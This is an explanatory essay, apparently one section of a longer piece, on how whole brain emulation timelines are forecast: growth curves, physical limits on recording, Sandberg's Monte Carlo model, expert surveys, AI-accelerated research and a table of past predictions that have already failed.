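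Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by fitting an S-curve to early data and predicting that growth will soon stop. Modis, who estimates that he has fitted at least 15,000 S-curves, warns that fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low, so he tries several fits and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he attributed to bad luck because it was within the expected error.

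Defenders of extrapolation can accept that every technique has a limit but argue that the overall trend does not. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the computing needed for genetic data, describes Moore's law as a long exponential made of many S-curves, with a new technique taking over as an old one levels off. The history of chips supports this view, and so does the change of sequencing machines around 2008. But the trend continues only if a successor arrives each time, and the argument gives no way to tell whether the next one will take two years or twenty. Data on the old technique cannot help predict this. Physics sometimes can, by showing how far a technique could go and what its successor would have to do better.

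### Heat, damage and scattered light

In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues made such calculations for the mouse. They considered recording all 75 million neurons in its brain a thousand times a second, which is fast enough to catch every spike. They assumed that a living brain can warm by about 2°C over a period of hours without severe damage, which allows the equipment to release about 40 milliwatts of heat. The mouse brain itself uses about 15 milliwatts. They also assumed, as a first guess, that the equipment can displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume.

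An electrode detects spikes only from neurons within about 130 micrometres. If software could match every spike to the neuron that produced it, about 130,000 electrodes would cover a mouse brain. In practice the signals of neighbouring neurons overlap, and current methods can separate perhaps ten neurons per electrode, so the brain would need 7.5 million electrodes. The theoretical limit is probably around 100 neurons per electrode, because a single noisy voltage carries limited information, and even at that limit the brain would need 750,000 electrodes.

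Volume is less of an obstacle than one might expect. For 7.5 million wires to fit into 1% of a mouse brain, each would have to be about 0.4 micrometres thick. Chipmakers can produce structures that small, but nobody knows how to insert millions of separate wires without cutting connections or blocking blood vessels.

Brain tissue scatters visible light, so microscopes that use it can image only a few hundred micrometres deep. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which reaches one or two millimetres, but they need an intense pulse for every neuron in every frame. At a thousand frames a second, the pulses would deliver about 10 watts to a mouse brain, 250 times what it can tolerate. Much more responsive dyes could reduce this to around 100 milliwatts, which is still too much for continuous recording. Very short experiments might be possible anyway, because the brain takes two or three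 minutes to heat up.

| Approach | Improvement needed for a whole mouse brain | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Two-photon imaging, energy per pulse | About 250-fold | 8 |
| Implanted electronics, power efficiency | 100- to 1,000-fold | 7 to 10 |
| Scanning with a single beam, speed | About 10,000-fold | 13 |

Marblestone and colleagues call their figures first approximations and do not claim that recording a whole brain is impossible. They list ways around the limits, such as putting optical fibres inside the brain or developing dyes that work entirely in the infrared. They conclude that every existing method needs to improve by orders of magnitude, and that entirely new ones may be necessary. So extending the steady doubling in the number of neurons recorded to a whole brain means predicting inventions, which is riskier than predicting that a known method will get cheaper. Konrad Kording,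 who had helped to establish that doubling, co-wrote the paper. Human brains add to the difficulty because of their size. A sphere with the same volume would be about 13 centimetres across, and infrared light from outside would reach only the first millimetre or two.

None of these limits applies to fixed tissue. Light or electrons only have to cross a thin slice, and heat matters only if it damages the sample. A laboratory can also take as long as it needs, whereas recording activity across a whole brain requires measuring every part at the same moment. A shortage of microscopes can delay a map, but it doesn't limit how large a brain laboratories can map. An exponential forecast is therefore easier to defend for mapping than for recording.

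### Progress from time or from effort

Moore's law makes cost depend on the calendar, as though improvement would arrive whatever anyone did. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from studying aircraft, that cost depends on how many units people have made. In Wright's law,

**cost = B × x^(−w)**

where x is the total number of units produced so far, B is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. Each time the total doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. This was the law that did slightly better than Moore's in Nagy and colleagues' tests.

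The two laws are hard to distinguish in the data because total production itself grew roughly exponentially in nearly every industry that Nagy and colleagues studied. If production grows at a rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and under Wright's law cost falls as e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with a yearly rate of w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

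Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when the growth of production changes. If output suddenly grows faster, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. If output stays constant, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly over time, because each doubling of total output takes longer. A laboratory that maps the same number of neurons every year doubles its total in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

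The finished whole-brain maps contain about 300,000 neurons in all, roughly a thousand times as many as the first worm map, which amounts to ten doublings. If Wright's law explains the 165-fold fall in price over those doublings, each one cut the price by about 40%. By a rough calculation, another 100-fold fall would take nine more doublings, bringing the total to about 160 million neurons, or a little over two mouse brains. Allowing for the falling price, the mapping would cost about half a billion dollars. On Moore's law the same fall takes 35 years, but on Wright's law a determined funder could bring it about much sooner by paying for more mapping.

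That estimate rests on two prices from different animals, so it isn't reliable enough for budgeting. It also treats the whole fall in price as a result of experience with mapping, when much of it came from better microscopes and from AI that traces neurons. Much larger industries drive progress in machine learning and computer chips, so mapping more brains won't speed it up. Staining tissue, correcting the traces and other parts of the work depend more on the field's own experience.

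Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably under 5,000 even including neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. If progress depends on effort, there is a lot of room to speed it up. One large programme could pay for an eightfold increase, from 500 people to 4,000, whereas the chip industry could never grow its workforce that much in a few years. A small field can also shrink quickly, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that the presence or absence of a single contributor can change its course.

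This weakens Kurzweil's comparison of technology with a gas. A trend averaged over thousands of companies should be fairly smooth, but one that depends on a few dozen laboratories will jump when one of them finishes a project and stall when another loses its grant. K is therefore probably larger for such a trend than the average for industrial products.

Nagy and colleagues could not separate the two laws because their database contained too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth. A fully funded mouse connectome would be such a case. Mapping its 70 million neurons would increase the total mapped more than 200-fold within a few years. If the price per neuron fell much faster than its historical rate, that would be evidence for Wright's law.

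## From separate trends to one date, and how past dates have fared

Computing, brain mapping and neuroscience each have their own date, and an emulation needs all three to have arrived. Its date is therefore the latest of the three:

**date of emulation = the latest of (computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date)**

Suppose enough computing becomes affordable in 2042, a map of a human brain becomes affordable in 2059, and neuroscientists work out how to turn the map into a model in 2090. Emulation needs all three, so it comes in 2090. If computing became affordable ten years sooner, the date would still be 2090, because faster progress in computing doesn't make up for slower progress in neuroscience.

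The rule matters even when no stage is obviously slow. Suppose each of the three stages has an even chance of being ready by 2050, independently of the others. The chance that all three are ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. For an even chance of an emulation by 2050, each stage would need about a 79% chance. If the stages tend to succeed or fail together, the joint chance is higher, but it can't exceed one in two. A forecaster who finds a median date of 2050 for each stage and gives the same date for emulation is too optimistic.

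In practice, the stages also affect one another. If neuroscientists showed that a model could leave out proteins, they would cut the computing it needs by a factor of up to 100 million, according to the 2008 roadmap, and bring the computing date forward. But if they can only learn a neuron's rules from finished maps, part of their work has to wait for the mapping. Ten years of mapping followed by twenty years of analysis would take thirty years, whereas doing both at once would take twenty.

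### How the 2014 model works

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied the rule to uncertain dates. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg generated 100,000 imagined futures. For each one, his program took these steps:

1. It drew a level of detail, usually close to level 5 on the roadmap's scale (ion channels and voltages), with a spread of one level either way. The roadmap's estimates then gave the computing power needed.
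2. It drew a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It drew a random sample of past data on the price of computing, fitted an S-shaped curve to it, and found the year in which the budget would buy enough.
4. It drew a year for serious work on scanning to begin, at any time in the next 30 years.
5. It drew the time needed to succeed at scanning, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the result was negative, it dropped the minus sign.
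6. It drew the time needed for the neuroscience, counted from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. It took the latest of the three dates.

In one possible run, the program draws level 5, a budget of $100 million, a start in 2030, 12 years for scanning and 25 for neuroscience. This example uses the supercomputer trend since 2008 in place of a randomly drawn curve. Level 5 needs 10^22 operations a second in the roadmap's printed figures, so each dollar has to buy 10^14. At the price of the supercomputer El Capitan, a dollar bought about 3 billion in 2024, which is 15 doublings too few. At 2.2 years per doubling, the computer becomes affordable in 2057. Scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, so computing is the limiting stage and the emulation arrives in 2057. If the neuroscience had taken 35 years, the emulation would have arrived in 2065.

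### Three medians from one model

Among the runs that produced an emulation, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Computing was the last of the three requirements to be met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computing data and with pure exponential curves in place of S-shaped ones, keeping everything else the same.

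| Computing data | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs in which computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2006, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Published in 2001, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Pure exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The pure exponential gives by far the latest date. Computing improved faster after 2000 than before, and an S-shaped curve can bend to fit the recent speed-up, while a single exponential averages it with the slower decades. Fitting separate exponentials to different periods could give an earlier date, but Sandberg points out that one could then get almost any rate of progress by choosing where to break the data.

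The older data are more pessimistic overall than the newer, even though their median date is earlier, 2059 instead of 2064. The dates in the table count only the runs that succeed. With the older data, computing levels off too soon in 51% of runs. Many of these would probably have succeeded late if the curve had kept rising, so leaving them out makes the median earlier. Across all runs, the chance of an emulation by 2059 is about 24% with the older data and about 31% with the newer. With the newer data, half of all runs succeed by about 2072, rather than 2064. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible, and the same caution applies to these figures.

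Early data barely constrain where the S-shaped curves will level off. By 2100, the middle 90% of Sandberg's computing curves span a factor of more than 10^37. At the top of that range, a dollar's worth of hardware would have more computing power than physics appears to allow in a few hundred kilograms of matter.

Which stage comes last affects how much warning people would get. If computing comes last, researchers will probably have emulated small animals already and be waiting for larger machines. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of little apparent progress, and computers by then might be able to run many copies of an emulation at once.

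### Measurements and guesses in the model

Sandberg says his predictions should be treated with great caution, because the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". Only one of its inputs is a measured trend.

| Input | Where Sandberg got it | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Opinions at the roadmap's workshop | Still unknown |
| Computing needed at each level | Calculations in the roadmap | Two of the printed figures seem to be wrong |
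| Computer budget | Guess | Probably too low |
| Price of computing | Fitted to measurements published in 2006 | Twenty more years of data exist |
| Start of serious scanning | Guess | Later than in many of the runs |
| Time for scanning | Guess, by comparison with the genome project | Probably too short |
| Time for neuroscience | Guess | Still no agreed measure |

So the model uses exponential growth only for computing. Its dates for scanning and neuroscience do not depend on how much microscopes have improved in the past.

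The guess about scanning has held up worst. Sandberg regarded scanning as ordinary engineering that a project could finish in about a decade. Dropping minus signs also produces some very short projects, so in about one run in ten a project scans a human brain within two years of starting. Imaging a human brain with $10 billion worth of the kind of microscope that one group described in 2024 would take about 24 years. Scanning takes that long or longer in only 8% of the model's runs. The model also sets no budget for scanning, although the cost of mapping a brain has turned out to be one of the largest obstacles.

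The starting year needs updating too. Sandberg meant the year when laboratories move from exploring small samples to an industrial effort to scan whole brains. In 40% of his runs this happens before 2026. Nobody has begun such an effort for a human brain, and removing those runs moves the average starting year from 2029 to 2035. One could argue that the work began in 2023, when the US National Institutes of Health launched the BRAIN CONNECTS programme. According to Asimov Press, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. By then, ten years after the start, the model would typically have a finished scan of a human brain, which is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's.

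The computing assumptions were probably wrong in the other direction. A machine that cost less than Sandberg's upper limit of $1 billion already meets the roadmap's printed figure for spiking neurons. A project expected to cost tens of billions could also afford a larger computer, and raising the limit tenfold would make the computing date about seven years earlier on the supercomputer trend. But Sandberg counted only arithmetic, not the links between chips, which improve more slowly. He also left out power costs, although in some of his runs the first emulation uses more electricity than the world generated in 2010.

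Updating the model would therefore move scanning later and computing earlier in many runs. The overall median could move either way, but computing would probably be the limiting stage in fewer than 56% of runs, and neuroscience would probably be limiting more often than before. The updated date would then depend even more on neuroscience, the input for which nobody has any data.

### What other forecasters say

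Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They added a simulated body and environment to Sandberg's three requirements. They were most uncertain about whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around the technology would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation is achieved and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

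That is close to Sandberg's median of 2064, but the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability of little more than 25%. Eth and colleagues also chose 2063 as the end of a fifty-year period, rather than deriving it from a trend.

A much larger group gave later dates. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from it. For each species, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one member would have been emulated.

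| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each figure is the median answer, so the range from 2075 to 2200 reflects how unsure a typical participant was, not how much the participants disagreed.

The human date is also imprecise, because participants had to choose the closest year from a list. The list ran in steps of ten years from 2025 to 2095, and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". The median answer of 2125 could therefore stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137.

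The participants don't seem to have extrapolated a single curve of neuron counts. Going from the worm to the mouse takes almost 18 doublings, and they allowed 20 years for it, or about 13 months per doubling. Going from the mouse to a human takes only ten more, but they allowed 60 years, or nearly six years per doubling. They may have expected the step to a human to be harder for reasons other than size, such as cost or ethics, or they may simply have put the hardest item on the list far in the future.

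Only 7% of the conference contributors and 12% of the memory researchers responded, and 230 of the 312 finished the survey. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so strong views on emulation should have had less effect on who replied. Two of the three people who ran the survey work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies, and CryoDAO, which has similar interests, funded it. Any resulting bias would probably have made the dates earlier, but the survey's date for human emulation is among the latest published.

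It is harder to say what knowledge the answers draw on, since few neuroscientists have any reason to study the price of microscopes or the speed of chips. Wording can also affect the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in surveys of AI researchers, asking about the same goal in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The neuroscientists' median is best read as evidence that people who study brains expect emulation to be possible but distant. Only about 10% of them gave it less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved in humans.

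Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, is more optimistic. In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, he expects an accurate model of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He bases the estimate for small animals on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by trends.

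Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and says that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. That gives a range from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, which overlaps with the neuroscientists' range. He is also forecasting something easier than the survey's definition, which requires a match to a particular original. He expects the earliest emulations to combine data from many individuals and so to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality.

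The Allen Institute's article also describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", but it is about the report that Schons led, so it adds little independent support. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, gives a date only for brains with fewer than a million neurons, which it says could be emulated within the decade.

### Could AI compress the schedule?

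None of these forecasts assumes that machines will take over the research. If AI systems soon do science better and faster than people, neuroscience that would have taken decades might take months, and a forecast based on the past pace of human laboratories would give a date that is far too late.

The most detailed version of this future is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and far exceeds the best humans at every mental task by December 2027. In *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a post to an online discussion group, Clark (2025) reports that in the scenario brain uploading becomes an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. Clark thinks the dates may be wrong by many months but not by many years.

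*AI 2027* says that its team explored many other branches and is not particularly attached to the published scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid take-off in AI had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. An uploading date that depends on this take-off would have to move with it.

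How much AI could shorten the work depends on how much of the work has to wait for something physical:

**new time = old time × (share that waits + share AI speeds up ÷ speed-up)**

Suppose an emulation would take human researchers 40 years, and a quarter of that time is spent waiting for experiments and equipment. If AI does the rest 50 times faster, the total falls to about ten and a half years, and even at a thousand times faster it is still just over ten. *AI 2027* describes a similar limit in AI research, which doesn't involve waiting on biology. In its scenario, by September 2027 an AI company runs 300,000 copies of a system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 15 million researchers. Yet they speed up progress in AI software only 50-fold, because computing power limits how many experiments they can run.

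Brain emulation has much more to wait for:

| Work | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Designing microscopes, spotting damaged images | Building the microscopes, staining and cutting tissue |
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly all of it | Checking samples against expert work |
| Learning how neurons behave | Choosing experiments, fitting models | Raising animals, recording them, waiting for them to learn |
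| Computing | Writing faster programs, designing chips | Building chip factories and data centres |
| Testing the emulation | Running and scoring the tests | Observing the original animal for as long as the test lasts |

Proofreading is the clearest gain. Schons writes that a person may need 40 hours or more to correct a mouse neuron, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, and he expects software to do almost all of this work within a few years. He is sceptical that such gains will multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go, and some require skills that take years of bench practice to learn.

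AI could also reduce the waiting. It could pick the experiments that matter most, and laboratories could run thousands of them at once. Worms and young zebrafish grow in days, so studies of small animals need not take long. But an experiment on how a memory changes over a year takes a year, however well it is designed. If researchers then find that they recorded the wrong molecules, they have to start again.

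Imaging would make an uploading date of October 2028 hard to meet. At the speeds projected in 2024, imaging one human brain in six months would take nearly a million electron microscopes at half a million dollars each. In the branch of *AI 2027* where the race to build AI continues, factories run by AI are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. An economy that large could make a million microscopes, but only after the uploading date. Meeting the date would therefore require inventing, building and testing a far better way to scan brains within months. A superintelligent system might manage this, but it doesn't follow from any measured trend in microscopes.

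The case for a shorter schedule doesn't depend on 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put human-level AI in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. If they arrived in 2047 and the remaining experiments took 20 years, a human emulation would come in 2067, almost 60 years before the neuroscientists' median. The neuroscientists weren't asked what they assumed about AI, and those who assumed that humans would do the research have probably put the date too late.

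But this replaces one uncertain estimate with two. The AI researchers' median date had moved 13 years earlier within a single year, and Sarma and colleagues say that the field has no record of resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Nobody has measured how long the remaining experiments would take either, which the example puts at 20 years. In the formula, this number matters more as AI gets faster, because eventually only the waiting remains.

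### Dates that have already passed

A few people have predicted an emulation by a year that has since passed. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built in ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to simulate about 10,000 cortical neurons and which Kurzweil had cited in 2005. To reach the size of a human brain in ten years, the project's models would have had to double in size about every five months.

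It grew much more slowly. In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, which is less than two doublings above 10,000. Schons notes that the European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013, took up related goals. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against the project's direction the following year, and its leadership later changed. The project ended in 2023 with brain atlases and computing services for researchers, but no simulated human brain. Markram's claim therefore failed in 2019, and it would still have failed if the ten years were counted from the start of the European funding in 2013.

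Markram meant a biologically detailed brain, and nobody has come close to simulating one. If only the number of neurons mattered, Izhikevich's crude model would already have met the goal in 2005, four years before Markram's talk.

David Dalrymple made a much more modest prediction in 2011, when he was planning to work out the worm's nervous system by switching on some of its neurons with light and recording the others. He wrote in an online discussion that he expected to finish in two or three years and would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. He also admitted that, as a follower of Kurzweil, he tended to give dates that were too early. The problem is still open, partly because the tools came later than he expected.

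Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, has not yet arrived. Its accuracy will depend on whether people apply it to the Turing test or to a functioning artificial brain, since a chatbot could pass the test without providing any evidence about emulation. In 2005, he also predicted effective models of all of the brain by the mid-2020s. No such models exist for a human or even a mouse, unless "effective" includes models with mostly guessed wiring.

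| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain built in ten years (Markram) | 2009 | 2019 | Missed |
| Worm finished in two or three years (Dalrymple) | 2011 | 2013–14 | Missed |
| Worm solved before 2020 (Dalrymple) | 2011 | 2020 | Missed |
| Effective models of all of the brain (Kurzweil) | 2005 | mid-2020s | Missed |
| Price of supercomputing, cautious curve (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 2008 | 2024 | About two years too pessimistic |
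| A functioning artificial brain (Kurzweil) | about 2012 | 2029 | Not yet due |

The successful forecast was for the price of computing, which had a unit and decades of measurements, while the others were for working brain models, which had neither. Computing forecasts can also fail, as the roadmap's optimistic curve did. The list of forecasts is short, and people tend to remember bold predictions that failed. The list is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of a brain model in ten years, but it doesn't show whether the true date is 2050 or 2150.

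Sandberg's model will be hard to judge for a long time, because it gave only a 2.4% chance of an emulation before 2040. Schons's forecast for a fly or a fish can be checked by 2034, if people agree beforehand on what counts as accurate. His dates for the mouse and the human depend on success with these smaller animals, so if that success comes late, the later dates will have to move back as well.
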